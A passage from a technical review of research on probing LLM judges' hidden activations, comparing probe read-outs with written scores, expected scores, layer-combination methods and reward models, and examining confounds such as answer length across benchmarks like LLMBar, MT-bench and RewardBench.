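| ROCStories | 0.71–0.99 | 0.98–0.99 |
| MCTACO | 0.67–0.96 | 0.95 |
| CaTeRS | 0.62–0.77 | 0.78 |

The choice of training dataset hardly affected probes trained without labels. For example, a direction learned from news summaries picked the right story ending almost every time. The dataset mattered much more for supervised probes. Those trained on ROCStories or MCTACO transferred about as well as the probes trained without labels, but those trained on SummEval or CaTeRS did much worse.

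The researchers compared the directions themselves using cosine similarity,

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert},$$

which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, −1 for opposite vectors and 0 for perpendicular ones. Most pairs of unsupervised directions had a similarity above 0.7 once the sign was ignored. Similarities between supervised directions clustered tightly around zero, even though many of these probes worked on one another's datasets.

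Maiya and colleagues take the transfer results as evidence of a general feature of judgement that does not depend on the task. They suggest that training on labels makes a probe rely less on this feature and more on details of one dataset. The results also fit a narrower interpretation. Every contrast pair ended with a stated choice, so the shared direction may track whether that choice matches the one the model would have made. Such a feature would also transfer across tasks, because a model can agree or disagree with a stated choice whether it concerns a summary or a story ending. It would reflect the model's preference, but not necessarily any knowledge missing from its verdict.

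The near-zero similarity between supervised directions is weaker evidence than it looks, because with thousands of dimensions and only a few thousand examples, many different weighted sums can predict the same labels well. Two probes can have nearly perpendicular directions and still agree on most pairs. The researchers acknowledge that larger or more varied training sets might make the supervised directions more alike.

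### Pairs designed to mislead a judge

The LLMBar benchmark tests how well judges can tell which of two answers follows an instruction. Most of its subsets contain pairs designed to mislead an LLM judge. Maiya and colleagues trained probes only on the two ordinary subsets, Normal and Natural, and tested them on the misleading ones.

With Llama 3.1 70B, both types of probe and the verdict probabilities did worse on the misleading pairs, but the drop was much smaller for the probes on all but one subset. Four other models, from Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 2 27B, gave similar results, and the probes' advantage was clearest for the smallest model.

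This is better evidence of robustness than a test on more pairs like those the probe was trained on. But it does not establish what the probe detects, because some cue other than quality might carry over from the ordinary pairs. Mukherjee and Sitaram list the study as controlling for answer position but not for length.

### Removing the probe's direction

Transfer and robustness concern what someone can decode from the activations. To test whether the probe's direction also affects the verdict, Maiya and colleagues removed it while Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models judged MT-bench pairs. For a hidden vector $x$ and a probe direction $p$, they replaced $x$ with

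$$x' = x - \frac{x \cdot p}{p \cdot p}\,p.$$

In the worked example, removing the direction (0, 1) would turn the vector (3, 1) into (3, 0). The second number would become zero for every pair, which would remove all the information that separated the pairs. The researchers applied this edit to the last token after every layer and after the final normalisation, so the model could not pass on information along that direction at that token.

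The verdicts stayed about as accurate as before. Across five models and both types of probe, the F1 score changed by between −0.01 and +0.03. Maiya and colleagues take this as evidence that the models don't use the features the probes find. The preference was decodable, but the test gave no evidence that the probe's direction was causally influential.

They offer two possible explanations. A model with thousands of dimensions may contain several directions that predict the preference, so removing one leaves others intact. The probe may also read different information from what the model uses to reach its verdict. The model computes its verdict before writing "1" or "2", but the contrast-pair activations come from a "1" or "2" that the researchers supplied. The model may use different features to assess a stated choice than to make one.

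The null result may also be due to limits in how the directions were removed. The researchers found each direction after the last layer and removed that same direction at every layer, although an earlier layer may represent the preference along a different one. The edit also left earlier tokens untouched, so attention could still bring in information about the two answers. The experiment weakens the claim that these probes had found the models' true judgements, but it does not show that the models lack an internal preference that affects their verdicts.

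### A missing test of written reasoning

Maiya and colleagues show that a probe can beat a verdict the model gives without reasoning first. They did not test whether it can also beat a verdict the model gives after working through the two answers in writing.

Reasoning before a verdict could make a large difference on subjective tasks. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) introduced a benchmark of 1,800 pairs of creative and persuasive texts in English and Chinese, matched for grammar, factual accuracy and length. LLM judges without task-specific training averaged 53.9% accuracy. Reward models, which developers train to predict which answers people prefer, averaged 52.7% when they classified a text directly. Those that generated reasoning before their judgement had 30% higher accuracy. They had also been trained to judge, so reasoning alone may not explain the gain, but the result makes a reasoned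 verdict an important baseline for any probe of text quality.

### A larger comparison with outside judges

*JudgeBreak*, a 2026 benchmark, compares probes with stronger competitors, including reward models and a GPT-5.4 judge given no examples. It covers 95 settings, including creative writing, summarisation and safety, with texts in 10 languages and 33 genres. Probes on Qwen3-32B averaged 78.1% accuracy, compared with 70.1% for the best reward model or GPT-5.4 judge, but they won in only 43 of the 95 settings.

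A method can win fewer than half the settings and still have the highest average if it wins some of them by a wide margin. An 80-point lead in ten of 95 settings would add 8.4 points to the average. *JudgeBreak* reports gaps of about that size between probes and reward models on expert-annotated creative writing. Probes scored 96%, while reward models scored 11% to 15% and preferred the worse text on all 14 qualities tested. In specialised areas such as academic reviews and advertising copy, probes scored 85% and reward models 57%.

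The probe and the methods it was compared with had unequal access to labels. The researchers chose which layer to probe by cross-validation, testing candidate layers on labelled pairs held out from training. The zero-shot judge had no labels, and the reward models had learned from preferences in other data.

| Comparison | Labels for the probe | Labels for the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Probe without labels against verdict probabilities (Maiya and colleagues) | None, except perhaps to fix the sign | None |
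| Supervised probe against fine-tuned Gemma 2 (Maiya and colleagues) | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Probe against zero-shot GPT-5.4 (*JudgeBreak*) | Used to choose the layer | None |
| Probe against reward models (*JudgeBreak*) | Used to choose the layer | Preferences from other data |

Labels could have helped the alternatives a great deal. If a reward model picks the better text only 11% to 15% of the time, a developer with a few labelled pairs could reverse its choices and get 85% to 89%. The 80-point gap would then shrink to between 7 and 11 points. A probe trained without labels has the same sign problem, but in this comparison only the probe had labels to solve it.

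Labels also helped in choosing the layer. Selecting it by cross-validation raised probe accuracy by an average of 8 points, about as much as the probes' overall lead. The best layers for one model architecture did not carry over to another, so a developer would have to search again for each new model. But Maiya and colleagues found that the last layer worked about as well as any other on MT-bench. They tested this on only one dataset and with contrast pairs, so it may not apply to other tasks or other kinds of probe.

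*JudgeBreak* also tested GPT-5.4 as a judge with instructions optimised by DSPy, a tool that searches for prompts that score well on a chosen measure. This narrowed the gap between the judge and the probes on some tasks, but the judge remained sensitive to the order of the answers and still trailed the probes on the hardest creative and specialised tasks. This result is stronger evidence for probes than the zero-shot comparison.

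Comparing a probe on Qwen3-32B with a verdict from GPT-5.4 can help a developer choose an evaluation method. It cannot show that either model's internal representations contain a better judgement than the one it writes, because that requires a probe and a verdict from the same model, as in the experiments of Maiya and colleagues.

The quality of the labels limits every method. No method in *JudgeBreak* exceeded 57% on preferences from people in different cultures, or on judgements of creativity from Chatbot Arena, where users vote between chatbots' answers. The annotators disagreed so much that there was little shared preference for a probe to learn or a judge to match.

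## Do a model's internal signals rate single answers better than the score it writes?

Maiya and colleagues' probes compare two answers at a time. Some tasks, such as sampling many answers to one prompt and keeping the best, need a separate score for each answer. A judge that writes whole-number scores will give many of them the same score. The simplest way to separate them is to use the expected score, which is the sum of each possible rating times its probability.

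Suppose a judge rates two answers from 1 to 5 with these probabilities:

| Answer | Rating 3 | Rating 4 | Rating 5 | Written score | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 4 | 3.8 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 4 | 4.3 |

The judge writes "4" for both because 4 is the most probable rating each time. A's expected score is 3 × 0.30 + 4 × 0.60 + 5 × 0.10 = 3.8, and the same sum for B gives 4.3, so B ranks above A. But an expected score keeps only the average of the distribution, so a judge that gives 1 and 5 a probability of 0.5 each gets the same score of 3 as a judge that gives 3 a probability of 1.

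### Unstable scores and frequent ties

Girrbach and colleagues measured how much written scores vary and how often they tie. They took 5,000 prompts from the Tülu Preference Mixture, a dataset that pairs a preferred answer with a rejected one for each prompt, and had 12 judge models score every answer ten times at temperature 0.7. For the most stable judges, Qwen2.5 70B and Selene 70B, 70% to 80% of the scores matched the most common score for the same answer. For Llama 8B and Prometheus-v2 7B, only 40% to 50% did, even though Prometheus's developers trained it specifically to judge.

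A developer can remove most of this variation by always taking the most probable token, but ties remain frequent because the judges' scores cluster near the top of the scale. Qwen2.5 70B and Selene gave even the rejected answers an average of 7 to 8 out of 10. For two of the judges, the table below shows how often the answer preferred by GPT-4 scored higher than, the same as or lower than the rejected one.

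| Judge | Scale | Higher | Tied | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 1–5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| Llama 70B | 1–10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |

With a longer scale, Llama's ties fell by about 15 percentage points, and most of those ties became correct rankings. InternLM's ties fell by 35 points, but these split almost evenly between correct and incorrect rankings, as they would if the model had guessed. A finer scale or an expected score is only useful if the judge can tell the answers apart.

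### Three alternatives to the written score

Girrbach and colleagues then compared written scores with three internal read-outs, all taken just before the model replied. The first was the expected score on a 1-to-10 scale. The second was the probability of "yes" when they asked the model whether the answer was good. The third was a linear probe on the hidden activations.

They trained two versions of the probe. One used preference pairs that GPT-4 had annotated. The other needed no annotator, because it treated any answer from a stronger model, such as GLM-4 9B, as better than an answer from a weaker one, such as Llama 3.2 3B. Their average accuracies differed by at most one percentage point.

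The table shows average accuracy on ten pairwise benchmarks, some labelled by people and some by GPT-4. Each judge scored the answers separately, and the researchers checked whether the preferred answer scored higher. They broke ties between written scores at random. The probe column shows results for the version trained on GPT-4's annotations.

| Judge | Written score | Expected score | Probability of "yes" | Probe |
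|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus-v2 7B | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.75 | Not tested |
| Selene-1 70B | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.74 | Not tested |

Expected scores beat written scores by 4 to 6 points for the last three judges. The probes did no better than the best expected scores, averaging 0.73 to 0.80 against 0.80 to 0.82 for those three judges' expected scores. For Phi-4 both methods averaged 0.80, so a developer using it could get the same average accuracy without training a probe.

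Methods with equal averages can differ widely on individual benchmarks. For Phi-4, the probe reached 0.84 on MT-bench and the expected score 0.67, but on UltraFeedback the probe reached 0.68 and the expected score 0.82. The probe's MT-bench result is also above the 81% rate at which two people agreed on non-tied votes, while no judge's written score or token probabilities exceeded 0.68 on that benchmark. The probe may have detected something about the answers other than the judge's assessment of them. It did similarly well on JudgeBench, where other researchers' figures conflict with these.

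Prometheus had an accuracy of zero with both kinds of token probability. The researchers say the model did not follow these prompts. Guessing would give 50%, so they probably counted missing or tied scores as errors. A probe on the model's activations still reached 0.73, which shows that activations can carry usable information even when a model doesn't begin its reply with a rating.

### Why Qwen3 14B's expected scores failed

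Qwen3 14B's token probabilities were informative when Girrbach and colleagues asked it a yes-or-no question. The probability of "yes" reached 0.78, the same as the probe, while the expected score on the 1-to-10 rating reached only 0.64, ten points below the written score. The researchers describe the model's token probabilities as poorly calibrated and say the probe recovers the lost signal, but the yes-or-no result shows that the problem was the 1-to-10 rating.

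One possible cause is that some tokenisers, including Qwen's, split the number 10 into "1" and "0". The highest rating then starts with the same token as the lowest, so an expected score taken at that token would count a 10 as a 1 and put the best answers at the bottom. This fits a separate test in which the researchers ranked 22 models' answers to 1,000 prompts and compared the rankings with those of GPT-5-mini. Qwen3's expected scores had a rank correlation of −0.15, whereas its written scores had 0.40. If this explanation is right, a scale from 1 to 9 would fix the problem without a probe.

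### Matching human ratings

A read-out can rank two answers correctly but still predict poorly how highly people would rate each one. Girrbach and colleagues tested this on benchmarks where people or GPT-4 had rated single answers from 1 to 5. The table gives the average Pearson correlation, which is 1 when scores rise in exact proportion to the reference ratings.

| Judge | Written score | Expected score | Probability of "yes" | Probe |
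|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.53 | Not tested |
| Selene-1 70B | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.52 | Not tested |

The internal read-outs had no clear advantage here. Expected scores at best matched written ones, and the probes did worse for both Qwen3 and Phi-4. Phi-4's other probe, trained on stronger and weaker models' answers, reached 0.47. Qwen3's probe recovered a signal that the expected score missed, but the model's written score was the best guide to individual ratings.

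The probes' training helps explain this. They learned to separate good answers from bad ones, which pushes their outputs towards 0 or 1, while most reference ratings fall between those extremes. Pearson correlation penalises this mismatch even if the order of the answers is right. In the 22-model ranking test, which depends only on order, Phi-4's probe had a correlation of 0.43, its expected score 0.42 and its written score 0.38. Switching from written to expected scores produced bigger gains for the larger judges, from 0.30 to 0.45 for Llama and from 0.40 to 0.48 for Selene. GPT-5-mini supplied the reference ranking, so these figures measure agreement with another model.

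### Combining scores from every layer

Expected scores usually come from the last layer. In a method called LAGER, Lai, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, combine the scores that every layer favours. They apply the logit lens to each layer at the position where the model is about to write its score. This gives a raw value, called a logit, for each possible score at each layer. They add up the layers' logits using a weight $w_\ell$ for each layer, and convert the totals into probabilities:

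$$z(s) = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} w_\ell\, z_\ell(s), \qquad P(s) = \frac{e^{z(s)}}{\sum_{s'} e^{z(s')}}.$$

The final rating is the expected score under $P$. The simplest version of LAGER gives every layer the same weight. A tuned version learns the weights once for each model from a small set of human ratings and uses them on every benchmark. The language model stays unchanged.

Lai and colleagues tested six open-weight models on three sets of human ratings, FLASK, HelpSteer and BIGGen Bench. They measured Spearman correlation, which compares only the order of the scores. The table shows the average across the three sets for prompts that asked for a score without reasoning.

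| Judge | Written score | Expected score | LAGER, equal weights | LAGER, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| InternLM3 8B | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Tuned LAGER had the highest average for every model and also beat the score each model wrote after reasoning. The contribution of the extra layers varied by model. For Mistral Small, most of the improvement over the written score came from using an expected score. For Llama 3.3 70B, the expected score was worse than the written one, so the whole gain came from combining layers. With equal weights, the method did slightly worse than the ordinary expected score on Qwen2.5 and much worse on InternLM3, so some models need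 the human ratings.

Qwen2.5's expected score beat its written score in this test. Lai and colleagues' example prompt uses a scale from 1 to 9, so every rating is a single digit. This is consistent with the tokeniser explanation for Qwen3's failure, though Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 are different models.

The gain from adding layers could arise even if the middle layers hold no information that the last layer has lost, because averaging can flatten the probabilities. If the last layer's logit for a 4 is 3 points above its logit for a 5, and only those two scores are considered, the probability of a 5 is 0.05 and the expected score is 4.05. Averaging in a middle layer with equal logits for both scores halves the gap to 1.5, which raises the probability of a 5 to 0.18 and the expected score to 4.18. The middle layer added no information about the answer, but the less likely score now counts for more,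 which can change how a set of answers is ranked. Researchers could check for this effect by flattening the last layer's probabilities without adding other layers and measuring how much of the gain remains.

LAGER also failed to improve on the unmodified judge in a later comparison. Lyu, Do and Pergola (2026), in *Human-Residual Steering*, tested it with Qwen2.5 7B on 11 sets of human ratings, covering qualities such as the coherence of summaries and the naturalness of dialogue. Its average correlation was 0.425, compared with 0.449 for the unmodified judge, and it was not the best method on any of the 11 sets. Their own method, which changes the activations at one layer using corrections learned from human ratings, reached 0.579. Researchers have less reason to optimise a rival method, but the result suggests that LAGER's gains may depend on the model and task. Mukherjee and Sitaram, whose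 main results concern pairwise choices, also report a null result on rubric scoring.

### Does judging need less capacity than writing?

In *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose that judging an answer requires much less of a model than writing one. If so, a small model might represent a good assessment internally even when it cannot write a sensible score. They use probes to try to extract that assessment, in a method called INSPECTOR.

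Llama 3 8B answered maths problems from the GSM8K and MATH benchmarks and difficult science questions from the GPQA benchmark. A much larger model, DeepSeek-V3, then rated each answer from 1 to 5 on five qualities: consistency with the problem, logic, informativeness, fluency and factual accuracy. The probes had to predict these ratings from the activations of four smaller models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

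The small model reads the question, the answer and the scoring instructions. At each layer, the researchers combine the vectors of all the tokens, for example by averaging them, and reduce the result to 50 numbers. They add a few statistics about the vectors and the model's attention, then test how well a simple classifier predicts DeepSeek's ratings from each layer. The final classifier uses up to five of the best layers. Averaging over tokens worked better than using only the last token, and logistic regression worked better than more complex classifiers. The researchers trained on equal numbers of answers for each rating, typically fewer than 100.

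The probes predicted the exact rating with F1 scores of about 50% to 60%, and separated answers rated 4 or 5 from the rest with scores of 80% to 90%. They beat the small models' prompted ratings by more than 20 points on most tasks. Llama-2 7B performed about as well when trained on answers that Qwen3 1.7B's probes ranked highly as when trained on data selected by DeepSeek.

This shows that small models' activations contain enough information for a rough filter. It is weaker evidence that the models represented a good judgement internally but didn't write it. The probes learned from DeepSeek's ratings, while the prompted models were given no examples. On MATH, the prompted logic ratings of Qwen3 0.6B and 1.7B had F1 scores of 18% and 15%, no better than random guessing among five equally common ratings. A model that misinterprets the scale could score that badly, and a classifier trained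 on a few hundred ratings would learn both the scale and the quality of the answers. The scores also measure agreement with DeepSeek, including any mistakes it makes. Li and colleagues acknowledge that relying on one rating model may introduce bias.

The experiment also doesn't directly test the hypothesis, which is about how judging an answer compares with writing one. It mainly compares two ways of getting a rating from the same small model. A direct test would compare how well a model solves problems with how well it assesses solutions to them. Spotting a muddled solution may well be easier than producing a correct one, but an inaccurate prompted rating doesn't show that the model failed to solve the problem.

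The evidence on model size is mixed. Maiya and colleagues found that small models' probes often beat much larger models' prompted judgements, which suggests that size is not the main limit on a rough comparison. Li and colleagues also found that larger models did not always have better probes. When judging the fluency of MATH solutions, the probe on Llama 3.2 1B reached 96.3% and the one on Llama 3.1 8B reached 92.7%, though there were so few examples that the gap may come from fewer than 20 answers. But Lai and colleagues report, in slides for a conference talk, that LAGER's gains grew with model size across Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. If small models already held most of what is needed for judging, those gains should level off early. A small model may therefore be enough to filter out poor answers, while a larger one helps to match human ratings more closely.

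### When the first token disagrees with the text

Token probabilities can mislead if the model would not have begun its reply with an answer. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested this in *My Answer is C*, using multiple-choice questions and six chat models. They compared the answer letter most probable as the first token with the choice in the model's full reply. They asked each question ten times with the options in different orders. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, they told the models to give only a single letter.

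| Model | Answers that differed | Accuracy from text | Accuracy from first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama-2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

The text was more accurate for every model, although the difference was less than one point for the three from Mistral. Many mismatches occurred because the model began with a phrase such as "Sure" or refused to answer. First-token probabilities were also more sensitive to the prompt. When the prompt for a set of opinion questions included a sample reply of "Answer: C", Llama-2 70B appeared from these probabilities to choose C about 85% of the time. When the prompt told the model to start with a letter and gave no sample reply, the figure was 32%.

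Written answers to the opinion questions also changed less when the options were reordered, for every model except Mixtral. Some of that stability may come from refusals, because a model that refuses all ten times looks perfectly consistent. Llama-2 7B, which had one of the largest gaps in consistency, refused about half of these questions. Refusals can also favour first-token scores over text scores. The same model refused every MMLU question about moral scenarios, so its written answers scored zero on that subject, while its first-token probabilities still selected answers.

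A second study, *Look at the Text* (2024), also found that written answers were more robust to changes in the prompt than first-token probabilities. The two methods were about equally robust when the first token matched the text, but this was true of only one model tested, Mistral. Both papers advise against relying on first-token probabilities alone.

Later work on LLM judges supports that warning but does not support preferring text in general. Villuri and colleagues found severe position bias when they forced a verdict from judges that would have started with another token. The same problem can make an expected score useless, as it did with Prometheus. When a judge does begin with a rating, its probabilities often give a better score than the one it writes. In the tests by Lai and colleagues, expected scores beat written scores for five of the six open-weight models and for GPT-4o-mini,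 where the average correlation rose from 0.51 to 0.55. The 2024 tests used only the most probable letter, so they could not show this benefit. Lai and colleagues also read the probabilities at the point where the score belongs, such as after the word "Score:", which avoids the problem of conversational openings.

Hu and Levy (2023) found that directly measured probabilities were better than a model's prompted answers, which looks like the opposite of what the 2024 papers concluded. According to Wang, Ma and colleagues, Hu and Levy advised against replacing probabilities with prompting when a task translates easily into a direct measurement. For example, a researcher who wants to know whether a model favours one sentence over another can compare the probabilities it gives to each. A first-token test instead asks a question in a prompt and reads the probability of an answer label, so the prompt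 can make the test go wrong even if direct probabilities are reliable.

The quality of an answer is harder to measure from a model's internal signals. The closest direct measure is the probability the model gives to the answer itself, which a method called GPTScore uses. When Lai and colleagues tested GPTScore on the same six open-weight models, its average correlation with human ratings ranged from −0.14 to 0.22, and it did worse than the written score for every model.

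## Does the probe read quality or a shortcut such as length?

Most of the probes described so far learned from labels, and such a probe can predict those labels without reading the model's judgement. It may memorise its training examples or learn a surface feature that correlates with the label, such as answer length.

A linear probe can memorise its training labels because a hidden vector has thousands of numbers. When these outnumber the training examples, the probe can usually fit any labels, even random ones. Testing on new examples exposes most memorisation, but not a surface confound, which also predicts the test labels.

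### Control tasks and shuffled labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for memorisation. They studied probes that predicted each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For their control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. Grammar does not predict these tags, so a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They then defined

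$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. Because the network could memorise almost any set of tags, its accuracy on the real task is much weaker evidence than the linear probe's that ELMo encodes parts of speech.

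Other researchers have criticised this control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random tags create an unnatural task that is best solved by pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the probes read a model with random weights, so the control score depends on both the activations and the probe.

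Control tasks are also hard to apply to LLM judges. The review *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) notes that they suit properties of single words and that it is less clear how to extend them to whole sentences. A word recurs many times in a dataset, but a particular pair of answers usually appears only once, so a probe cannot reuse a memorised label. Researchers who probe judges can instead shuffle the human labels and train a second probe on the shuffled labels. That probe should score about 0.5 when choosing between two answers. A higher score would indicate a flaw in the procedure, such as choosing the best of many layers by their test results.

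Shuffling all the labels cannot rule out a surface confound, because it breaks the label's link to length as well as its link to quality. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a stricter control. Its probes predict success from a model's hidden states, and success is more common at some positions than at others, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The researchers shuffled labels only among states at the same position, which kept each position's success rate intact. The real probes still beat these controls by an average AUROC of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure.

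The equivalent control for a judge would shuffle labels only among pairs with a similar difference in length. On a benchmark where people prefer the shorter answer 80% of the time, a control probe could then score about 0.80 by detecting length, and only accuracy above that would be evidence that the original probe reads anything else.

### Fifty judges on misleading pairs

Mukherjee and Sitaram tested 50 open-weight judges on LLMBar's adversarial pairs, where the worse answer looks better on the surface. They trained two kinds of logistic regression probe on activations from the position just before the judge's verdict, using both answer orders.

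The lens probe applies the logit lens at every layer and combines the results. For a judge with 40 layers, it learns 40 weights and a constant. The residual-stream probe starts from the activation vectors themselves, which the researchers compressed to 48 numbers using principal components. They tested both probes by five-fold cross-validation, on pairs held out from training.

| Read-out on adversarial LLMBar | Average accuracy |
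|---|---|
| Verdict from one order | 0.483 |
| Order-averaged verdict | 0.456 |
| Lens probe | 0.758 |
| Always choosing the shorter answer | 0.799 |
| Residual-stream probe | 0.846 |
| Lens probe, surface features removed | 0.610 |
| Residual-stream probe, surface features removed | 0.686 |
| Residual-stream probe, shuffled labels | 0.507 |

The verdicts were less accurate than guessing, although the same judges had a median accuracy of 89% on LLMBar's easy pairs. Averaging over both answer orders lowered accuracy further. Always picking the longer answer would score about 20% here, while always picking the first would score 50%, so position bias had been raising accuracy towards 50% until averaging removed it.

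A simple average of the logit-lens results over all layers scored only 0.461, so the improvement came from the trained weights. Suppose a middle layer favours Answer 1 by $q + c$ and a later layer favours it by $q + 3c$, where $q$ is how much better Answer 1 is and $c$ is how much longer it is. A probe can combine the two layers to recover quality:

$$3(q + c) - (q + 3c) = 2q.$$

It can also combine them to get a preference for short answers:

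$$(q + c) - (q + 3c) = -2c.$$

Training selects the combination that best predicts the labels. On LLMBar, always picking the shorter answer is more accurate than the lens probe.

### Removing length from the activations

To find out how much the probes relied on such cues, Mukherjee and Sitaram measured nine surface features, including length, position and formatting. They regressed these features out before training the probe. In this kind of correction, a linear regression predicts the activations from the surface features, and the researcher keeps only what the prediction misses:

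$$\tilde h = h - (As + c),$$

where $s$ holds the surface features and $A$ and $c$ are the fitted coefficients.

After correction, the residual-stream probe's accuracy fell from 0.846 to 0.686, and the probe lost nearly half of its advantage over chance. The lens probe lost more than half of its advantage. Both still beat their shuffled-label controls, and the corrected read-out did so for all 50 judges. Length was the main confound. On the four benchmarks where the researchers compared both corrections, removing length alone gave almost the same result as removing all nine features.

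If better answers tend to be shorter, this correction also removes some information about quality, and 0.686 understates how much the activations contain. The correction can also leave information about length behind, because linear regression removes only a straight-line relationship. Suppose four pairs have length differences (Answer 1 minus Answer 2) of −3, −1, 1 and 3, and one activation is −1 when Answer 1 is shorter and 1 when it is longer. The best-fitting line has a slope of 0.4, and subtracting it leaves 0.2, −0.6, 0.6 and −0.2. A probe that treats any value above −0.4 as "Answer 1 is longer" would still be right for three of the four pairs.

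A second control, which does not depend on a straight-line relationship, used a subset of LLMBar balanced for length. On this subset, the probe scored 0.684 and the order-averaged verdict scored 0.482. Because the probe's score is so close to 0.686, leftover traces of length are unlikely to explain the result.

Unmeasured features could still contribute. For example, if the benchmark's builders produced the misleading answers differently from the good ones, the activations might reflect that difference. Mukherjee and Sitaram therefore claim only that a signal predicting human preference is decodable after they control for the features they measured.

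### Results on eight benchmarks

The researchers repeated the comparison on seven other sets of paired answers. The column for the length-only classifier shows how accurately length alone predicts the preferred answer.

| Benchmark | Length-only classifier | Verdict | Order-averaged verdict | Lens probe | Residual-stream probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 0.96 | 0.620 | 0.684 | 0.840 | 0.907 |
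| LLMBar, adversarial | 0.80 | 0.483 | 0.456 | 0.758 | 0.846 |
| RewardBench, easy | 0.77 | 0.690 | 0.815 | 0.868 | 0.879 |
| MT-bench | 0.62 | 0.626 | 0.697 | 0.739 | 0.756 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.59 | 0.566 | 0.616 | 0.623 | 0.631 |
| JudgeBench | 0.52 | 0.516 | 0.545 | 0.540 | 0.548 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.51 | 0.564 | 0.608 | 0.622 | 0.647 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.49 | 0.551 | 0.582 | 0.563 | 0.555 |
| Average | 0.66 | 0.577 | 0.625 | 0.694 | 0.721 |

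The lens probe beat the single-order verdict on every benchmark, by an average of 11.7 percentage points, and in 89% of the 400 combinations of judge and benchmark. Since related judges may share strengths and weaknesses, the researchers also grouped the 50 judges into 21 model families. The average gain was positive in every family.

Order-averaging, which needs neither a probe nor labels, accounts for 4.8 points of the 11.7-point gain. Most of the rest comes from RewardBench 2 and LLMBar. On the other six benchmarks, the lens probe beat the order-averaged verdict by an average of only 1.5 points, and the residual-stream probe by 2.6.

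### Predicting the gain from length

Mukherjee and Sitaram propose the length-only classifier as a diagnostic, which they call the surface-confound score. A developer can compute it from a small labelled sample before training any probe. They tested it by ranking the eight benchmarks by this score and by the lens probe's gain over the single-order verdict. Spearman's rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)},$$

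where $d_i$ is the difference between a benchmark's two ranks and $n$ is the number of benchmarks. Four benchmarks differ by one place, PKU-SafeRLHF differs by two and the rest match, so the squared differences add up to 8 and $\rho = 1 - 48/504 = 0.90$.

The correlation rests on only eight data points, but it stayed between 0.86 and 0.96 when the researchers left out any one benchmark. Scores from one run correlated at 0.95 with the gains in a second run. Across all 400 combinations, a score 10 points higher went with a gain about 5 points larger. The judges' average accuracy predicted the gain poorly, with a correlation of 0.21.

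The correlation has two possible explanations. Mukherjee and Sitaram's is that surface features mislead judges most on benchmarks where these features are closely tied to the label, which leaves more for a probe to recover. The other is that a probe trained on the labels can gain most on these same benchmarks by learning length. The correlation would be high in either case, so evidence that the probe has recovered a hidden judgement has to come from the controls for surface features.

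The probe does worse under those controls on RewardBench 2. The nine surface features alone predicted the benchmark's labels with an accuracy of 0.980. After the researchers removed these features, the probe was only 8.6 points more accurate than its shuffled-label control. If that control scored about 0.5, the corrected probe scored about 0.59, below the 0.684 of the judges' order-averaged verdict. This comparison puts the probe at a disadvantage, because the judges could still use the surface features. Even so, most of the probe's success on RewardBench 2 appears to depend on surface features, while a substantial part of its success on LLMBar does not.

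Mukherjee and Sitaram argue that a length-only classifier would make a poor judge, because it needs labels from the benchmark it scores and does no better than chance where length is uninformative. Their probes have much the same weaknesses, since they also need labels from the benchmark and scored only about 0.54 on JudgeBench, where length carries almost no information. The probes' advantage over the classifier is the signal that remains after length is removed.

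As a rule of thumb, the researchers suggest reading the activations when the score is above roughly 0.75 and using order-averaging below that. They advise rechecking the threshold in new settings because it comes from the same eight benchmarks.

### Where the gain disappears

Neither kind of probe did meaningfully better than order-averaging on JudgeBench, and both did slightly worse on HH-RLHF, a set of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers. Mukherjee and Sitaram expected this because length hardly predicts the label on either benchmark.

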